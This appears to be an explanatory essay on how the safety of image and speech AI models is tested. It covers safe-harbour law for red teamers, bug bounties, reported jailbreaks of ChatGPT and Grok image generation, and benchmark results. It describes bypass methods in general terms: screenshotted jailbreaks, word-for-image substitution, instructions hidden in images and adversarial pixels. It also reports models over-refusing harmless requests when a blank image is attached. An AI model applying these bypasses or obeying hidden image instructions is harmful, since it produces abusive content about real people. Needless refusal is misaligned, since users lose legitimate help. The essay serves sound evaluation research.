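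National security is a weak reason to test only text. A novice trying to grow a virus would probably photograph a failed culture and ask what went wrong. A spy could imitate a minister's voice on the telephone, and a hacker could hide instructions for an AI agent in an image attached to an email. CAISI's hijacking test already uses simulated emails, so adding image attachments would be a fairly easy first step.

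## Testing without the developer's permission

Anyone with an account can test a model once it is on sale. A researcher can send ChatGPT a thousand photographs of handwriting, or ask Grok for pictures of nurses and count how many are women. She chooses the questions, signs no confidentiality agreement and needs nobody's approval to publish. But she has only black-box access to the finished product, and trying to make its safeguards fail will probably break the company's terms of service.

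### What an ordinary account can show

Uninvited testers have found many of the known weaknesses in AI models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists safeguards that fail in less widely spoken languages, gaps in image generators, and ways to remove a model's safety training through the company's own fine-tuning service. These testers work on the version the public uses, rather than an early checkpoint that may behave differently.

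Refusals are harder to interpret. As with GPT-4's refusals to name people in photographs, a tester can't tell from a refusal whether the model lacks the ability. Longpre and colleagues point out that she also can't tell whether a filter blocked the prompt, the model declined, or the app blocked a finished picture. If she does receive a forbidden picture, every check has failed. An ordinary account is therefore much better for proving that a product's safeguards can fail than for measuring what the model can do.

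Limits on use make rare failures easy to miss, just as short test periods do. If a prompt gets past the safeguards once in 20 attempts on average, a tester needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work. That would take six days on an account that allowed ten pictures a day. During that time, the company could change the model or its filters without telling the tester. Longpre and colleagues write that rigorous testing often requires continued access to a fixed version, which companies with closed models rarely provide.

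### Suspensions and lawsuits

Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited many of the techniques behind these findings. OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Still, the researchers knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most details to protect the people involved, so readers can't judge whether the companies had other reasons for the suspensions.

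The best-documented case concerns Midjourney's image generator. Reid Southen, an artist, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, reported that it had a "visual plagiarism problem": it reproduced copyrighted images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can soon cost a tester hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. Southen is one of Longpre's co-authors, so this account is partly his own. Midjourney also changed its terms to threaten legal action, telling users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

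Fear of such consequences can lead researchers to avoid images altogether. After informal conversations with colleagues who do safety research, Longpre et al. concluded that some might study text instead because visual outputs are more provocative. They did not speak to anyone who had been frightened off safety research completely, so their conclusion may understate the problem.

In the United States, a company could also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to a computer, or section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. How either law applies to a jailbreak is complicated. But when the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI argued in court that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

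The Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. This policy doesn't stop a company from suing. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of the bug-bounty platform HackerOne, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. For example, it may not cover someone who counts how often an image generator draws nurses as women, because that person isn't looking for a security flaw.

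### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues want AI companies to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people for good-faith research that follows its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts, and would reinstate any researcher it had penalised by mistake. Both would cover research into anything the usage policy forbids, including abusive images, as long as the research itself was legal.

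In return, testers would have to report flaws promptly, protect other people's data, and keep the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Longpre and colleagues argue that a harasser could not get protection just by claiming to be a researcher, because protection would depend on conduct and a harasser would fail an investigation afterwards. This would work only if someone other than the company could judge whether a tester acted in good faith, a decision Meta and Anthropic had reserved for themselves.

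Account suspensions need a faster remedy because monitoring software can't easily distinguish testers from abusers. Under one proposal, universities or nonprofits would approve researchers and give them access through traceable keys. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. A company could still undermine this by accepting only a few friendly partners, so Longpre and colleagues offer a simpler alternative, an open appeals process with independent review.

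Longpre and a wider group returned to the subject in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposed standard forms for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, and a system for passing a report to every company it affects. Such a system would be useful for image generators, since a trick that works on one company's product may well work on another's.

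Companies have adopted only parts of these proposals. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 paper. On its Bugcrowd page from that year, the company promised to protect "model issues research" that followed its policy. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

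In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) published safe harbour terms for AI research that companies can adopt. A company that adopts them promises not to sue researchers, relaxes some of its terms of service, and supports researchers if someone else sues them over authorised work. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic among its customers but names no AI developer that had adopted the new terms. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's own policy covers people who look for vulnerabilities in its information systems, and Anthropic asks them to do no more than is necessary to prove one exists. This does not amount to permission to test what a model will say about a photograph.

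### What bug bounties pay for

A bug bounty offers an uninvited tester permission and money, but the main programmes have little interest in images or sound.

| Programme | What it rewards | Findings about images, audio or video |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Hijacked agents, leaks of company information, ways round account restrictions | No separate category; OpenAI may consider a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy |
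| Anthropic, March 2026 | Universal jailbreaks that answer a set of harmful biology questions, up to $35,000 | Only if they help extract those answers |
| Google's AI programme | Security flaws in its AI tools, up to $30,000 | Problems with a model's content don't qualify |

OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks from its public programme, although it sometimes runs private contests on subjects such as biological threats. It does pay for attacks in which an outsider uses text to hijack someone else's AI agent. Instructions written inside a picture might qualify, but the attack would have to work at least half the time. Even if OpenAI applied the same standard to images, a flaw that produced one degrading picture in 20 attempts would not meet it.

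Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives accepted testers free access to a copy of its latest model and classifiers. In exchange, they sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Testers who join therefore give up much of the freedom they would have with an ordinary account.

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives two reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of the company's earlier programme. The first is that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes the harm hard to assess. The second is that it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same, and Google pays only the first person to report a bug. The second reason applies to images as much as to text, but the first is much less convincing for images, because a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague harms someone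 outside his own session. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that the newer programme still leaves out content problems.

### Mindgard's findings about ChatGPT

Mindgard, a British AI security startup, reported two separate failures of ChatGPT's image safeguards in the first half of 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Mindgard discovers that ChatGPT can produce sexualised images of fictitious and real people |
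| 28 January | It reports the finding to OpenAI |
| 19 February | It publishes the finding |
| May | It reports a second failure, involving graphic violence and sexualised images, and gets an automated reply |
| June | The BBC contacts OpenAI about the second failure and reports it; OpenAI adds safeguards |
| 22 June | Mindgard publishes its own account of the second failure |

Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) gives the dates of the first finding. Mindgard went public 22 days after telling OpenAI. Under the usual 90-day rule, it would have had to keep the details secret until late April. Deciding how long to wait is difficult when a flaw involves images of real people, because waiting gives the company time to fix the flaw but leaves possible victims unaware of it.

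OpenAI said it had fixed the first problem. In June, however, Mindgard showed the BBC a new image and said another approach still worked, according to the BBC report in Graphic Online, *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*.

The second failure began with a widely shared prompt used for jokes. A slightly altered version led ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.4, to produce pictures of AI-generated adults with severe injuries, and some that suggested sexual violence. The prompt did not specify any of this. Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher who found the problem, said the pictures left him "shaken, and in tears".

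After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt" and that it combines automated checks with human review. Mindgard replied that further small changes still produced disturbing pictures. According to Malwarebytes, OpenAI's documentation describes classifiers that check the request and a reasoning model that checks the finished picture. Both checks must have failed for these images to reach a user.

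Mindgard sells this kind of testing, so it benefits from alarming results. But BBC journalists saw some of the images and how Mindgard had prompted the chatbot, so it is hard to doubt that the safeguards failed. The reports don't give a failure rate, and a prompt that works every time is a much more urgent problem than one that works once in 500 attempts. The case also reflects poorly on how OpenAI handles reports. Mindgard believes the company made some effort to block the prompt after the May report, but OpenAI took further action only when a broadcaster contacted it.

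### Counting Grok's public images

In early 2026, outsiders could measure Grok's failures without generating any images themselves. Elon Musk had announced on Christmas Eve 2025 that Grok could edit images, and users of X, his social network, were soon asking it to undress women and children in photographs. Chatbot conversations are normally private, but many of these requests and Grok's replies were public posts.

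In one ten-minute window, Reuters journalists counted 102 attempts to have Grok put people in bikinis (Hendrix, 2026, *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'*). Grok complied with about one in five. If those attempts were a random sample, the true compliance rate would probably be between 12% and 28%.

They were not a random sample. At the same pace, users would have made nearly 15,000 attempts a day, but ten minutes can't show whether that pace continued overnight or through the following week. The count was therefore poor evidence of the total, though it was good evidence that Grok's safeguards were failing often and in public.

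Public posts also leave out what people did with Grok in private, and any post deleted before the count. They don't reliably show a person's age or whether she agreed to the edit. Some early requests were consensual, according to Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, and not every sexualised picture is illegal. A count also doesn't explain why 80% of attempts failed. Grok may have refused some of them, and a filter may have stopped others. A lower success rate the next week wouldn't prove that the safeguards had improved, because users might have started asking for worse things.

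Mindgard took the riskier approach of trying to bypass Grok's safeguards. In July it told Axios that a jailbreak could make Grok produce sexual and violent images, and provided a video of the jailbreak working. When Axios tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused, according to *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (Axios, 2026). Mindgard said the attack might need several attempts. This is plausible, since an unreliable attack is quite likely to fail a few times in a row, but readers must still rely on Mindgard's video as evidence that it works. The company behind Grok, which Axios calls SpaceXAI, did not respond.

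Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, suspected that more testing would turn up material that "will trigger police at your door". Police have arrested people for making child abuse images with Grok, in some cases after X reported them, according to Techdirt. X's monitoring might not distinguish researchers from these users.

### Testing for sexual images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that tracks child abuse material online, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The IWF's *New guidance for parents and carers* says companies must evaluate their models before release to make such abuse harder. But the most obvious test, asking the model for an illegal image, could itself be a crime. A company's safe harbour wouldn't prevent prosecution, because it protects a researcher only from being sued by that company.

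*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) warns that developers and researchers can face criminal liability for abuse images that other people make with their models. A company that wants to avoid this liability has a good reason to test its models, but may commit an offence by doing so.

The UK's Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, lets ministers create a legal defence for testers they authorise. The defence can cover tests for child abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Ministers may set conditions, charge fees and make breaches punishable by a fine. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), companies had either been barred from testing for such material or faced serious legal risk.

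Ministers must authorise each tester under the Act, and can do so only after making regulations that Parliament approves. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act*, a law firm's guide for police forces, noted in July 2026 that the Act was not fully in force. The official text of *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026) was then still marked "prospective". That section criminalises making or adapting an image generator to produce child abuse images. The UK government says the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse, not ordinary AI developers. A British researcher who tested ChatGPT for such images without authorisation would still be breaking the law if it produced any.

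US federal law on child sexual abuse material has no exception for research or testing. Arkansas exempts good-faith testers from its own law, but this doesn't protect them from federal prosecution (Mithani, 2025, *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). Congress could pass a narrow safe harbour. The Department of Justice could instead publish a promise not to prosecute, which would be quicker but easier for a later administration to withdraw. A Senate bill introduced in 2026 would have NIST produce benchmarks and tests for synthetic abuse images (PolicyRisk, 2026, *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

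OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) proposes clear legal rules that would allow good-faith red teaming with images. It also proposes that states criminalize deliberate attempts to generate abuse material, even when safeguards block them. The two proposals need to pass together, because if a state adopted only the second, a tester could commit a crime by typing a prompt that the model refused.

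In the EU, what a tester may do depends largely on national criminal law. The 2011 directive on child sexual abuse required member states to criminalise the production and possession of child sexual abuse images, including realistic computer-generated ones, but allowed them to create defences for scientific and similar purposes. A researcher who works with colleagues in Paris and Berlin therefore has to check both countries' laws. The AI Act's new ban on systems that generate this material doesn't determine what testers can legally make.

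In CNA's *There's one easy solution to the AI porn problem*, Pfefferkorn argues for a safe harbour because offenders will attack a model's safeguards whatever the law says, so the current rules mainly stop the people who would report the weaknesses. Filtering the training data doesn't solve the problem either, because models can combine things they learned separately. In a harmless test of this, Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University and her colleagues removed about 94% of a model's training data for a concept such as images of children. The model could still produce an image of a child wearing glasses.

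Opponents worry that an offender could pose as a tester, or that a careless tester could let the images leak. It is also far from obvious that anyone should create such images, even privately and for a good purpose. Some politicians also don't want to be seen giving large technology companies more immunity. The last objection is weak, since a safe harbour limited to testing wouldn't excuse a company for releasing a dangerous product. The first two are strong enough to rule out exempting everyone who claims to be doing research.

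Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors. That would exclude most impostors, but also every tester the company hadn't chosen. Britain's scheme could do better because a minister can authorise an independent charity or university. For this kind of material, a short list of authorised independent testers seems preferable to the broad safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues propose for other research.

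Some tests don't produce any images. Researchers at MIT and Thorn, an American child-safety nonprofit, studied small add-ons that people use to adapt downloadable image models. They fed random numbers into an adapted model, measured how the add-on changed its internal calculations, and stopped before it produced a picture. According to WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, the method correctly identified every add-on in their tests that was specialised for child abuse images. A website that hosts thousands of models could use it to screen uploads.

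The method detects models that somebody has adapted for abuse. It does not test whether an ordinary chatbot's safeguards might fail when users try to get around them, which a red teamer would also want to know. It also needs access to the model's internals, so nobody could run it on ChatGPT or Grok from an ordinary account.

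## How tests of image, audio and video inputs are built

When OpenAI prepared to release GPT-4's image input, it already had text-based safety tests for the model. The easiest way to test a new kind of input is to convert such tests, by replacing words with pictures or reading the prompts aloud. Testers can also write new tests for pictures or speech, turn red teamers' discoveries into automated tests, or make images meant to mislead the model. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, so readers can learn little from a score unless they know how testers built the test.

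### Written tests turned into pictures

OpenAI converted GPT-4's tests to include images in two ways. In prompts about subjects such as self-harm, sex and violence, it replaced up to two words with "image synonyms", such as a picture of a knife in place of "kill". It also made screenshots of known text jailbreaks. Software that searches typed prompts for suspicious phrases can't find them in a screenshot, because the words are stored as pixels.

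To fix the problem, OpenAI ran images through software that reads any text in them, then checked that text as if the user had typed it. Safety training and the refusal system together met OpenAI's target of refusing 100% of one set of screenshots. After training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice and every request for a conclusion about a person that a photograph can't support, such as a judgement of their personality.

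These results date from 2023 and describe a model that OpenAI has since replaced. They may also make the model look better than it was, because OpenAI used image synonyms both to train it and to test it. OpenAI made these by having GPT-4 pick the two most harmful phrases in a written request and replacing them with pictures from the web. Reviewers then removed the bad replacements. A model could learn to refuse requests in this format and still comply with a harmful request that comes with an ordinary photograph.

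Every converted prompt also starts as a harmful sentence that somebody has already written. Suppose a man photographs his neighbour's front door and types, "How would I open this without a key?" The photo is harmless and the question is common, but the request is risky because the door belongs to someone else. A tester who started from a list of harmful sentences would be unlikely to think of this case.

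### Written tests read aloud

To test GPT-4o, OpenAI converted its written prompts to audio with Voice Engine, a speech synthesiser, and played the audio to the model. It scored only the words of the reply, except in tests where the sound mattered, such as those for copied voices. Using this method, OpenAI found that GPT-4o answered safely 95% of the time in text and 93% in speech, and avoided needless refusals 81% of the time in text and 82% in speech.

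This is good evidence that safety training can transfer from text to speech. If GPT-4o had learned to react only to typed words, spoken requests should have got past its training far more often. The second pair of figures also shows that the model did not stay safe in speech merely by refusing more requests of every kind.

The result does not settle the question, because the test used synthesised speech, which is clear, comes from one person and is never interrupted. The 93% therefore doesn't show how GPT-4o would have responded to the same user with background noise or interruptions. OpenAI's anecdotal evidence that these weakened the safeguards is compatible with the result.

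Text that depends on spacing or symbols loses part of its meaning when a synthesiser reads it aloud. Formulas and computer code sound awkward, so OpenAI left out or rewrote tasks that contained them. The synthesiser can also misread a prompt, and a tester who looks only at the score may blame the model for the mistake.

OpenAI tested how GPT-4o handles different accents by generating speech from 27 English voice samples, from speakers in many countries, and comparing the results with those for three of its own preset voices. GPT-4o's safety behaviour did not vary between voices, and its scores on four tests of knowledge and common sense were slightly lower for the 27 voices. But Voice Engine, OpenAI's speech generator, produced all of this speech and may have smoothed out some features of a real speaker's accent.

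Quality checks can also remove speech that is hard to recognise. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *VoxSafeBench*, a large test of speech models in English and Chinese that mostly uses synthetic voices. They discarded any synthetic clip in which transcription software got more than 5% of the words wrong. That removed 9.2% of the African English clips and 6.8% of the Indian English ones, but at most 5.3% of the clips in any variety of Chinese. The check makes sense in a test of judgement, since a model can't respond properly to words it can't recognise, but it also removes some of the speech that a product is most likely to misunderstand.

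Synthetic speech is still a reasonable substitute for many purposes. Wang and colleagues had people record some of the same scripts, and the average scores for the human and synthetic versions differed by about three points or less across four conditions.

### What the scores count

| Measure | What testers count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Harmful requests that the model declines | A model that refuses everything gets 100% |
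| Safe-completion rate | Replies that contain nothing the developer's policy forbids | A reply can be safe because the model misunderstood |
| Over-refusal rate | Harmless requests that the model declines | Testers must agree on what is harmless |
| Paired difference | The change in a rate when the same request moves from text to another modality | Other things may change along with the modality |

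OpenAI now reports safe completion for images. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes giving the model forbidden requests that combined text and pictures, using a test introduced for ChatGPT Agent. GPT-6 Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did slightly worse on hate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Safe completion suits newer models better than a count of refusals does, because a model can give a safe and useful reply without refusing, such as telling the man at his neighbour's door how to find a licensed locksmith.

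Researchers also disagree about what a good refusal looks like. In 2023, OpenAI counted a refusal as correct in style only if it was short. By that standard, training raised GPT-4's score on illicit requests from 44.4% to 72.2%. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026), which tests models with several images at once, classes a short refusal without a reason as incomplete. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" would therefore fail, though it would pass OpenAI's 2023 test. By the newer standard, 87% of GPT-5.1's safe answers were correct refusals, compared with 13% of GPT-4o's.

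A model that misunderstands a request can also appear to behave well. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight speech models with recordings of harmful and stereotyped requests. OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 was the safest overall, but 9.9% of its replies were safe only because it had misunderstood the request. If OpenAI improved the model's ability to understand speech without changing its safety training, some of those replies could become harmful.

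The paired difference is the most useful measure for deciding whether text results carry over:

difference = rate in the other modality − rate in text

For GPT-4o's safe answers in speech, the average difference is 0.93 − 0.95, or −2 percentage points. In a test of 100 requests, this could mean that two replies became unsafe, or that twelve became unsafe while ten others became safe. Testers therefore need to report how many replies changed in each direction.

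Averaging over several models can hide opposite effects. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) shows whether each model gave more toxic replies to audio or to text. Microsoft's Phi4 tended to give more toxic replies to audio and Alibaba's Qwen2 to text, although both differences were small.

### Tests made for speech

Some risks do not appear in text alone, so converting written tests will not reveal them. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) cites recent work in which the danger came from the words combined with who was speaking or with background sounds. To find such problems, testers have to start from how people use their voices.

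OpenAI did this for GPT-Live in July 2026, with two sets of prompts. One came from recordings by ChatGPT users who had agreed to share them. For the other, OpenAI generated text from its safety policies, aiming at rare and difficult cases, and converted it to speech. The table compares GPT-Live-1 with the model behind Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's earlier voice feature. Higher scores are safer.

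| Subject | Real prompts: old model | Real prompts: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts: old model | Synthetic prompts: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

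Results on the synthetic and real prompts differ most for emotional reliance, where a user comes to depend on the chatbot for company or support. GPT-Live-1 did much better than the old model on synthetic prompts and slightly worse on real ones, though OpenAI says the drop was not statistically significant. Synthetic prompts alone would have shown an improvement in every category.

The difference makes sense because a prompt generated from a policy usually makes the risk fairly clear, whereas a lonely user may reveal it gradually over a long conversation. OpenAI points out that the real prompts are often more ambiguous, have longer histories, and sometimes come from users who keep pushing for an unsafe answer.

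The real prompts also put the old model at a disadvantage, because OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing voice models had not handled ideally. A new model of equal ability would look better on such a set, so part of GPT-Live-1's lead on illicit behaviour may come from this selection. The selection also makes the result on emotional reliance more worrying, because the new model didn't improve despite its advantage.

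OpenAI writes that it transcribed the real recordings, generated the model's response and then evaluated it, but does not make clear whether GPT-Live-1 received the audio or only the transcripts. If it received only the transcripts, the test left out tone, accent and noise, which are among the best reasons for using real recordings.

OpenAI advises developers who test their own voice products to start with synthetic audio and a single request, then move to saved recordings. This order helps them find the cause of a failure. If a product handles a synthetic request correctly but fails on a recording of the same words, the developer knows to check the audio first.

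Some qualities only show up in conversation. OpenAI had people compare GPT-Live with the earlier voice feature for pleasantness and flow, and they strongly preferred GPT-Live. Such ratings work well for judging whether a model interrupts too often, but they don't test safety, and a more pleasant voice could well make emotional reliance worse.

For part of VoxSafeBench, Wang and colleagues wrote requests whose wording is harmless. In one task, a child's voice asks how to use a power drill, a question any adult could ask. GPT-4o-Audio gave direct instructions every time, while Gemini 3 Pro took account of the speaker's age in 39.5% of cases. When the researchers gave text models the same questions with a written note that the speaker was a child, the best model responded appropriately 92.5% of the time.

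Failure to detect cues in the voice and background explains only part of this. Leading models could usually identify the cues when the researchers asked about them directly, but often failed to act on them. The researchers had reminded the models that the voice and background might matter, so ordinary users would probably see worse results. A tester who converted written prompts into speech with an adult voice would miss the problem.

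The scoring is open to challenge because a model got credit only if it mentioned the cue. A model that told every user to wear goggles and younger users to fetch an adult might get no credit, even though that would be sensible advice for a child. A model that confidently treats high voices as children's will also annoy some adults.

### From red teamers' discoveries to automated tests

Nobody can write a test for a fault they haven't thought of, which is the main reason for letting people explore a model freely. GPT-4's red teamers found several faults that converted text would not have exposed:

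- The model sometimes merged two labels that were close together in a scientific diagram, creating a term that doesn't exist. It also missed mathematical symbols and misread colour codes.
- It could confuse left and right in medical scans, which doctors read as if the patient were facing them. It also sometimes gave a right answer and then a wrong one to the same question about a scan.
- It knew the historical meaning of the Templar Cross but not that American hate groups have adopted it.
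- When a tester showed it a woman's picture and asked for advice for her, it talked about body weight.

The last fault is an example of a red-team finding that led to a test. OpenAI put it in a wider category, conclusions about people that the evidence doesn't support. Reviewers checked the red teamers' examples, and OpenAI used those examples to train the model to refuse requests for such conclusions. It also built an automated test that counted the refusals.

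A test that counts only refusals rewards a model for refusing every question about a person. OpenAI used a better test for GPT-4o's voice. The model was supposed to refuse to guess how intelligent a speaker was but give a cautious answer about an accent, so a model that refused everything would have failed the accent questions. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 60% in an early version to 84% at release.

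An automated test can also repeat a red teamer's example without testing the wider problem it revealed. A set of 100 pictures of the Templar Cross would measure only whether the model knew about that symbol. To test whether it recognises symbols that hate groups have borrowed, a tester needs many different symbols, including some that OpenAI did not use in training.

Automated tests make it easy to retest a finding under new conditions. For example, OpenAI reused some of the GPT-4o red teamers' material with a variety of voices to check whether its safeguards held for different speakers.

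Red teamers tested GPT-Live without the product's outer safeguards. They started with a version that had no safety training, so OpenAI could see which problems needed attention, and then tested two improved versions. Their tests covered childlike voices, scams and distorted audio, among other topics. They found that sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm needed the most work, while the model already followed OpenAI's policy on copying voices. Emotional reliance was also the area where GPT-Live-1 failed to improve on real prompts.

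### Images made to mislead a model

Academic researchers often try to make a model give unsafe answers. Some put harmful text inside a picture. Others make small changes to the pixels that a person may hardly notice, and others combine an altered image with a harmless-looking prompt. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful reply.

That rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researcher has searched for images that work. Researchers typically calculate pixel changes on a model whose internals they can see, and the changes may not work on another model or after an app shrinks the picture. A low success rate against a commercial product may therefore reflect the app's image processing more than the model's resistance to the attack.

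Controlled comparisons show more about why a model fails. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that anyone can download on 472 harmful requests, combining three kinds of text prompt with eight image conditions. These conditions included no image, a blank image, a harmful scene and a picture of harmful words.

When the typed request was openly harmful, the image usually made little difference. Five models refused more than 90% of the time regardless of the image, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate fell from 90.7% without an image to 76.9% with a harmful one.

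The most informative prompt asked the model to list the steps for the activity in the picture, so only the image was harmful. All ten models refused more often when the picture contained harmful words than when it showed a harmful scene. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, refused 89.2% of the pictures of words and 57.8% of the scenes. Screenshots of text, like those OpenAI used for GPT-4, may therefore be an easier test than photographs, and a model with a perfect score on screenshots could still have serious failures on scenes.

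*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) found something similar in commercial image editors. A Gemini editor blocked 87.1% of edits with harmful instructions, and a GPT editor blocked 81.6%. When the picture was violent or hateful but the instruction was neutral, such as a request to improve the image quality, the editors blocked only 24.2% and 22.4%. Such a large gap suggests that they rely mainly on the words, though they surely shouldn't block every neutral edit of such pictures, since a newspaper may need to sharpen a photograph of a war.

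### The same request with and without an image

Testing whether images make a model less safe requires comparing its replies to prompts with and without images. Researchers at Appen, a company that supplies data and human testers to AI developers, had 26 red teamers write 363 text prompts and a matching version of each with an image. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) describes the first round, in which 17 people rated the replies for harm without knowing which model had written them. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) reports a repeat of the test on newer models. Both papers give the results as attack success rates.

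| Model | Text only | With an image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 26% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 12% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B | 63% | 61% |
| Pixtral Large | 60% | 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31% | 47% |
| Qwen Omni | 33% | 35% |

Text-only tests of OpenAI's models would have shown a small improvement, from 30% to 26%, but with images the success rate tripled. This is strong evidence against assuming that text results will hold for images, or that the difference between the two will stay the same in the next model.

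The table can't show whether images are safer or more dangerous in general. In 211 of the 363 image prompts, the picture was harmless and the harmful part was in the text, while only 63 combined a harmful picture with harmless text. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gave fewer flat refusals than their predecessors, which left more room for harmful replies. The table uses figures from the appendix of the paper by Ford and colleagues, which largely agree with the overall rates Van Doren and Ford published in 2025. The paper's main text gives different figures for some of the older models. All eight models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

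Even in a carefully matched pair of prompts, the mere presence of an image can change how a model responds. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank white image to 100 harmless questions about sensitive subjects, and three of the four commercial models refused far more often than without it.

| Model | Refused without an image | Refused with a blank image |
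|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 13% |

The extra refusals came mainly on sensitive subjects. With completely neutral instructions, the refusal rate rose by at most two percentage points for three of the four models. Telling the three affected models to ignore the image reduced the increase by only 6 to 12 percentage points.

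The researchers ruled out several simple explanations. Qwen3-VL-8B showed a similar effect on their own computers, where no company's filter could have caused it. To check whether longer prompts alone caused refusals, they replaced the image with filler text of the same token length. In 33 of 100 comparisons, the largest blank image led to a refusal and the filler text led to an answer. The reverse happened once. If the image had no effect, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be about four in a billion, the same as getting at least 33 heads or 33 tails in 34 coin tosses.

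Caution about attachments has some benefit, since the blank image also reduced harmful answers to dangerous requests by 5 to 18 points. But a model may also refuse a reasonable question about privacy only because the user attached a photograph.

This finding complicates most comparisons between text and images. If a model refuses a harmful request more often when a photograph comes with it, testers can't tell whether the model recognised the danger in the picture or became warier because a picture was present. They can separate the two by running the request with no image, with a blank image and with the real one. They should also report how often the model refuses harmless requests, because a high refusal rate on image prompts may partly reflect a general wariness of images.

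### The same request in text and speech

Savoldi and colleagues recruited 52 researchers to write and record the material for RedVox in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. In the spoken version, a person reads the harmful part aloud and a short typed question follows. In other versions, the whole request is text, either alone or with a recording of silence or noise.

Speech was the riskiest input overall. Depending on the model, between 10% and 44% of replies to spoken requests were harmful or borderline. The three commercial models did much better than most of the open ones, each giving clearly unsafe replies at most 3.1% of the time across the whole test. Across all eight models, the unsafe rate was 5.1% in English and 10.0% in the other languages. OpenAI's 2024 comparison of text and speech can't show a gap between languages if the prompts are all in one language.

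For most of the open models, adding even a silent recording led to more harmful replies than text alone, by up to 20 points in one case. But Zhang and colleagues found that blank images made several models more cautious. A tester therefore can't assume that an empty attachment has no effect, or predict whether it will make a model more or less cautious.

Wang and colleagues found that how well a model's behavior in text carries over to speech depends on the rule it is supposed to follow. Refusals of openly harmful requests carried over well, as they had for GPT-4o. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of these requests in English text and 92.1% in clear speech. But it protected secrets such as account numbers less reliably in speech. When users asked it to repeat, save or format them, it disclosed them in 23.9% of text cases and 77.7% of clear speech cases.

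Some users have a good reason to want their own account number read back, so not every disclosure is a serious failure. But the researchers applied the same standard to both modalities, and the difference of nearly 54 points is still large. Even when refusals transfer well between modalities, this is therefore weak evidence that other safeguards will.

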